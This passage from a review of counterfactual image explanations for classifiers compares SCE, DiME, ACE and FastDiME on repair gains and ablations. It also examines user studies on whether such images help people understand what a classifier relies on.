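With a gain of 69.6%, a classifier that started at 60% accuracy would reach 60 + 0.696 × 40 = 87.8%, and one that started at 90% would reach 97.0%. The measured gains were:

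| Images and explained classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Faces with a tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Faces with a tag, vision transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Tissue samples, ResNet-18 | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

A high flip rate can be misleading. On the tagged faces, DiME changed ResNet-18's label for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of these successful edits also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate ResNet-18. Most of the edits had apparently relied on quirks of that one network, so the user learned almost nothing from them about the tag. SCE flipped 94.0% of the labels, and all of its successful edits also changed the second network's answer.

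ACE failed on the squares for a different reason. It keeps changes small, but changing the background means repainting most of the image, so it flipped only 3.4% of the labels. Bender and colleagues chose a large shortcut to test whether methods neglect features that cover many pixels. They also compared how often each method changed the background with how often the background outweighed the square in the classifier's decisions. The ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME.

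On the tissue samples, which are the most realistic test, SCE's lead over FastDiME was much smaller. After the repair, 78% of the errors remained. SCE flipped only 53% of the labels on these samples, compared with 93% for DiME. SCE's perfect score on the imitation check covers only the images whose labels it flipped.

The check may also favour SCE somewhat. The second network and the smoothed copy that SCE uses for its search both learned to imitate the classifier, so they may resemble each other. The gains don't have this problem, because they depend on how well the repaired classifier performs.

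Bender and colleagues also removed SCE's components one at a time, using the squares:

| Component removed | Flip rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Lock | 98.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |
| Restoring unchanged regions and penalising distance | 100% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
| Smoothed copy | 2.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

Without the smoothed copy, SCE hardly ever changed a label. The lock greatly increased diversity but raised the gain by only 3.5 percentage points. Perhaps the gain rose so little because the squares contain a single shortcut, and one counterfactual that reveals it may be enough. A classifier with several faults would be a better test of the lock.

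The simulated user never overlooks a faint change or mistakes an artefact for a feature. Bender and colleagues consider this an advantage, because anyone can repeat the experiment and a method gets no credit for images that only confirm what people expect. The gain therefore measures how much a perfect viewer could learn from the images. A person might misread them. In an example from Spanos and colleagues, Stable Diffusion adds a blob that resembles a bus, and the viewer may conclude that buses matter to the classifier, when it may only be reacting to the pixels.

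*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026), a successor to SCE, replaces the specially trained diffusion model with a ready-made generator to reduce the computation needed, and uses masks to make the counterfactuals more varied. Zeid and Bender report that the results on natural and medical images match or exceed those of existing methods. The ready-made generator makes the approach easier to apply to high-resolution images, but the evidence that counterfactuals can help repair a classifier still comes mainly from the original SCE experiments.

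### Three meanings of "comprehensible"

Papers on counterfactual images often describe them as easy to understand, which can mean at least three things. Suppose an edit opens a person's mouth and adds earrings, and the classifier's label changes to "smiling".

- A viewer may find the new photograph **realistic**.
- A viewer may be able to **name what changed**, in this case the mouth and the earrings.
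- A viewer may be able to **predict the classifier's next answer**, for example for a different person with earrings and a closed mouth.

Someone can do well on the first two without learning anything about the classifier. The prediction is harder because it requires knowing whether the mouth, the earrings or both together changed the label.

Studies with people have tested different parts of this. The largest one here is by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, who asked people to find a classifier's biases. The table puts it next to three studies from papers on particular methods:

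| Study | Source of the images | Participants | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE, 2022 | Diffusion model | 20 | Judge the appearance of edited images | Two other methods |
| Bird teaching, 2022 | Regions of real photographs | 25 | Learn to tell two species apart | Two other methods |
| Finding biases, 2022 | Invertible network | 192 | Decide which features a classifier uses | Plain images with the classifier's answers |
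| V-CECE, 2025 | Diffusion model that repaints objects | 31 | Mark when the label should change | The classifier's own answers |

### Judging appearance

Augustin and colleagues' study of DVCE used unpaid volunteers who worked in machine learning or related areas but not on counterfactual images. They saw each original photograph with three edited versions, each made by a different method, in random order. They knew the target class and chose the images that had meaningful features of that class, looked realistic, or showed subtle but understandable changes. They could choose several images or none.

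DVCE did best on meaningful features but not on realism. Participants found 52.2% of the images from Blended Diffusion realistic, compared with 34.7% for DVCE and 24.6% for the L1.5 method. One reason is that Blended Diffusion sometimes changed the image very little. It hardly altered a siamang, a black gibbon, that it was meant to turn into a gorilla, so although 80% of the participants found the image realistic, only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla.

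The study therefore shows that realism and visible class features are different, but not whether the participants understood the classifier. They judged whether an image contained features of a gorilla. They weren't asked to judge whether the classifier used those features or to predict its output for another photograph.

### Learning to tell birds apart

*Making Heads or Tails*, by Vandenhende and colleagues, tested whether people can learn from counterfactuals. Their method finds matching regions in photographs of two birds, such as the heads, that would change the classifier's answer if they were swapped. It doesn't generate new images.

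The researchers hired 25 people through an online platform. They called the two species "class A" and "class B", because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" would reveal the answer. In the first phase, participants saw 10 photographs and could answer "don't know", which all of them did every time. They then studied 10 pairs of bird images that were blurred except in the regions chosen by one of the methods. Finally, they classified the 10 photographs from the first phase without the "don't know" option. The researchers repeated this for 155 pairs of species.

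With randomly chosen training pairs, participants classified 80.5% of the birds correctly after seeing the regions from Vandenhende and colleagues' method, compared with 77.4% for SCOUT and 76.7% for the method of Goyal and colleagues. When Vandenhende and colleagues selected pairs in which their method was better at matching the same body part, the scores were 82.1% for their method and 62.8% and 64.3% for the earlier two. The wider gap supports their claim that people learn more from comparing a head with a head than a wing with a head, although the selection favours their method.

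The study always scored answers against the bird's true species, not the classifier's label. The classifier was right about 81.5% of the time on these birds, so a participant who had learned the species perfectly would still mispredict many of its errors. The study also had no group that saw only ordinary photographs marked A and B. Such a group might have done as well or better, since its photographs would not have been blurred.

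*Two4Two* (2021) criticises research on explanations for lacking such comparisons. It argues that many studies show only that people can use a new method, and it proposes showing a control group images with the classifier's predictions. The paper reports an early study of this kind with 30 participants. Sixt and colleagues used the same artificial images in their larger study.

### Finding a classifier's biases

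The images show two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has it moved outwards. In some images the legs are in between, and the animal's colour then helps to tell the two apart, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks is also linked to the class, but not in these ambiguous images. The background and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

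Sixt and colleagues checked what the classifier had learned by changing one attribute and leaving everything else alone. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1%, the block shape in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%. The effect of the background had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but the distinction between block shape and background is less clear-cut than "relevant" and "irrelevant" suggest.

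The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z and can turn any such list back into an image exactly. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w. To create a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues moved along the weights and converted the result back:

new z = z + α · w, which raises the score by α · ⟨w, w⟩

If w = (3, 4), then ⟨w, w⟩ is 25, and a step with α = 0.1 raises the score by 2.5. These counterfactuals follow the classifier more closely than those from a diffusion model because there is no separate generator that could add other changes.

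A control group received a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another group saw five automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example images. In each group, participants watched training videos and then decided for five attributes whether the classifier used them. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 192 people whose responses counted:

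| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant, but the counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to notice in the grid. Many participants expected a relevant colour to separate the animals perfectly, so they ruled colour out when they saw a blue Stretchy. A series of images in which one animal gradually changes colour is less likely to cause that mistake.

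The counterfactuals also misled some participants about the background. Its colour changed by only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for the legs. Yet 21 participants mentioned this change in their written answers, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered to the classifier. Even a small unintended change can thus give people a false belief about the classifier, and diffusion models often make larger unintended changes, as when DiME altered pendants and hands.

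The figures may slightly overstate how well the counterfactuals worked. Sixt and colleagues recruited 80 people per group and excluded those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. This removed 9 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the last two groups lost more people because their explanations were confusing, the results leave out some of the people whom those explanations didn't help.

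The concept group did worse than guessing. The legs, colour and shape are all in the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them matters. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34). Achtibat and colleagues had much better results with their concept display. People using it recognised the influence of a black border 89.1% of the time. But Achtibat and colleagues had planted a single obvious fault in its own part of the image, and they chose the examples by relevance to the prediction.

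### When people think the label should change

In the V-CECE study, Spanos and colleagues showed 31 people street scenes that a classifier had labelled "stop", followed by the numbered edits that V-CECE had made. The participants marked the step at which the label should become "move", or answered that it never should. They also judged whether the image was free of serious visual errors. The table shows six of the eight classifiers:

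| Explained classifier | Edits until the classifier's label changed | Edits until people thought it should | Images without serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |

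People usually thought the label should change once the car blocking the road was removed. DenseNet needed an average of three more edits before its label changed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed less than one more. Spanos and colleagues see this as further evidence of a mismatch between DenseNet and people.

However, part of the gap comes from the study's design. V-CECE stops editing when the classifier's label changes, so participants could not choose a later step than that. A longer series of edits also leaves more room for disagreement. The edits often went wrong, and a classifier may keep the label "stop" because the inpainting model has left something strange on the road. Spanos and colleagues describe the results as early insights because there were few participants, and they plan to measure how much individual people disagree.

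People's judgements about visual errors contradicted FID. DenseNet's images had a worse FID than EfficientNet's (82 to 99, against 67 to 69), but people found about twice as many of DenseNet's images free of serious errors.

The participants said what the label should be, not what they expected the classifier to output, so the study measures how far people and classifiers agree. Someone who understood DenseNet well might have predicted that removing the car would not be enough.

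### Concept guidance and masks

Motzkus and colleagues tested none of the three kinds of comprehensibility for CoLa-DCE. Their reading of the misclassified brambling shows how experts can interpret such an explanation, but they designed the method and so are not typical users. Sixt and colleagues showed participants a concept display that resembles CoLa-DCE's example patches, but without a counterfactual image. Achtibat and colleagues also showed participants their display without one.

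There is more evidence for named concepts. The V-CECE study examined realism, and Kazimi and colleagues' study of DiffEx examined naming, although participants could read the name next to the image. Neither study tested whether people could predict the classifier's output for a new image, or how they interpret an image in which the named edit has failed, as in C-VCE's beard test.

There is even less evidence about masks. V-CECE repaints only a marked area, so its ratings measure how realistic one type of masked edit looks. The bird study hid everything outside the chosen regions from the viewer, which restricts the display rather than the edit. None of these experiments compared the same counterfactual with and without a mask.

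Researchers have asked people to predict a classifier's answers before, but not with these methods. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mertes and colleagues that did so with counterfactual images, two years before DiME. They also cite an experiment with saliency maps in which participants did poorly. Partly for this reason, they gave their own participants the easier task of deciding which features matter. This task is close to prediction but leaves out how the features combine. Someone may know that a classifier uses both legs and colour and still not know its answer for a red animal with Peeky's legs.

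A prediction test for masks could build on Sixt and colleagues' images. A mask around the animal would have kept the background unchanged, so the 12 people who thought the background mattered would have had no reason to think so. With a classifier that does use the background, the same mask would hide the bias from everyone. Testing both classifiers, with and without the mask, would show how much the mask changes people's understanding of each.
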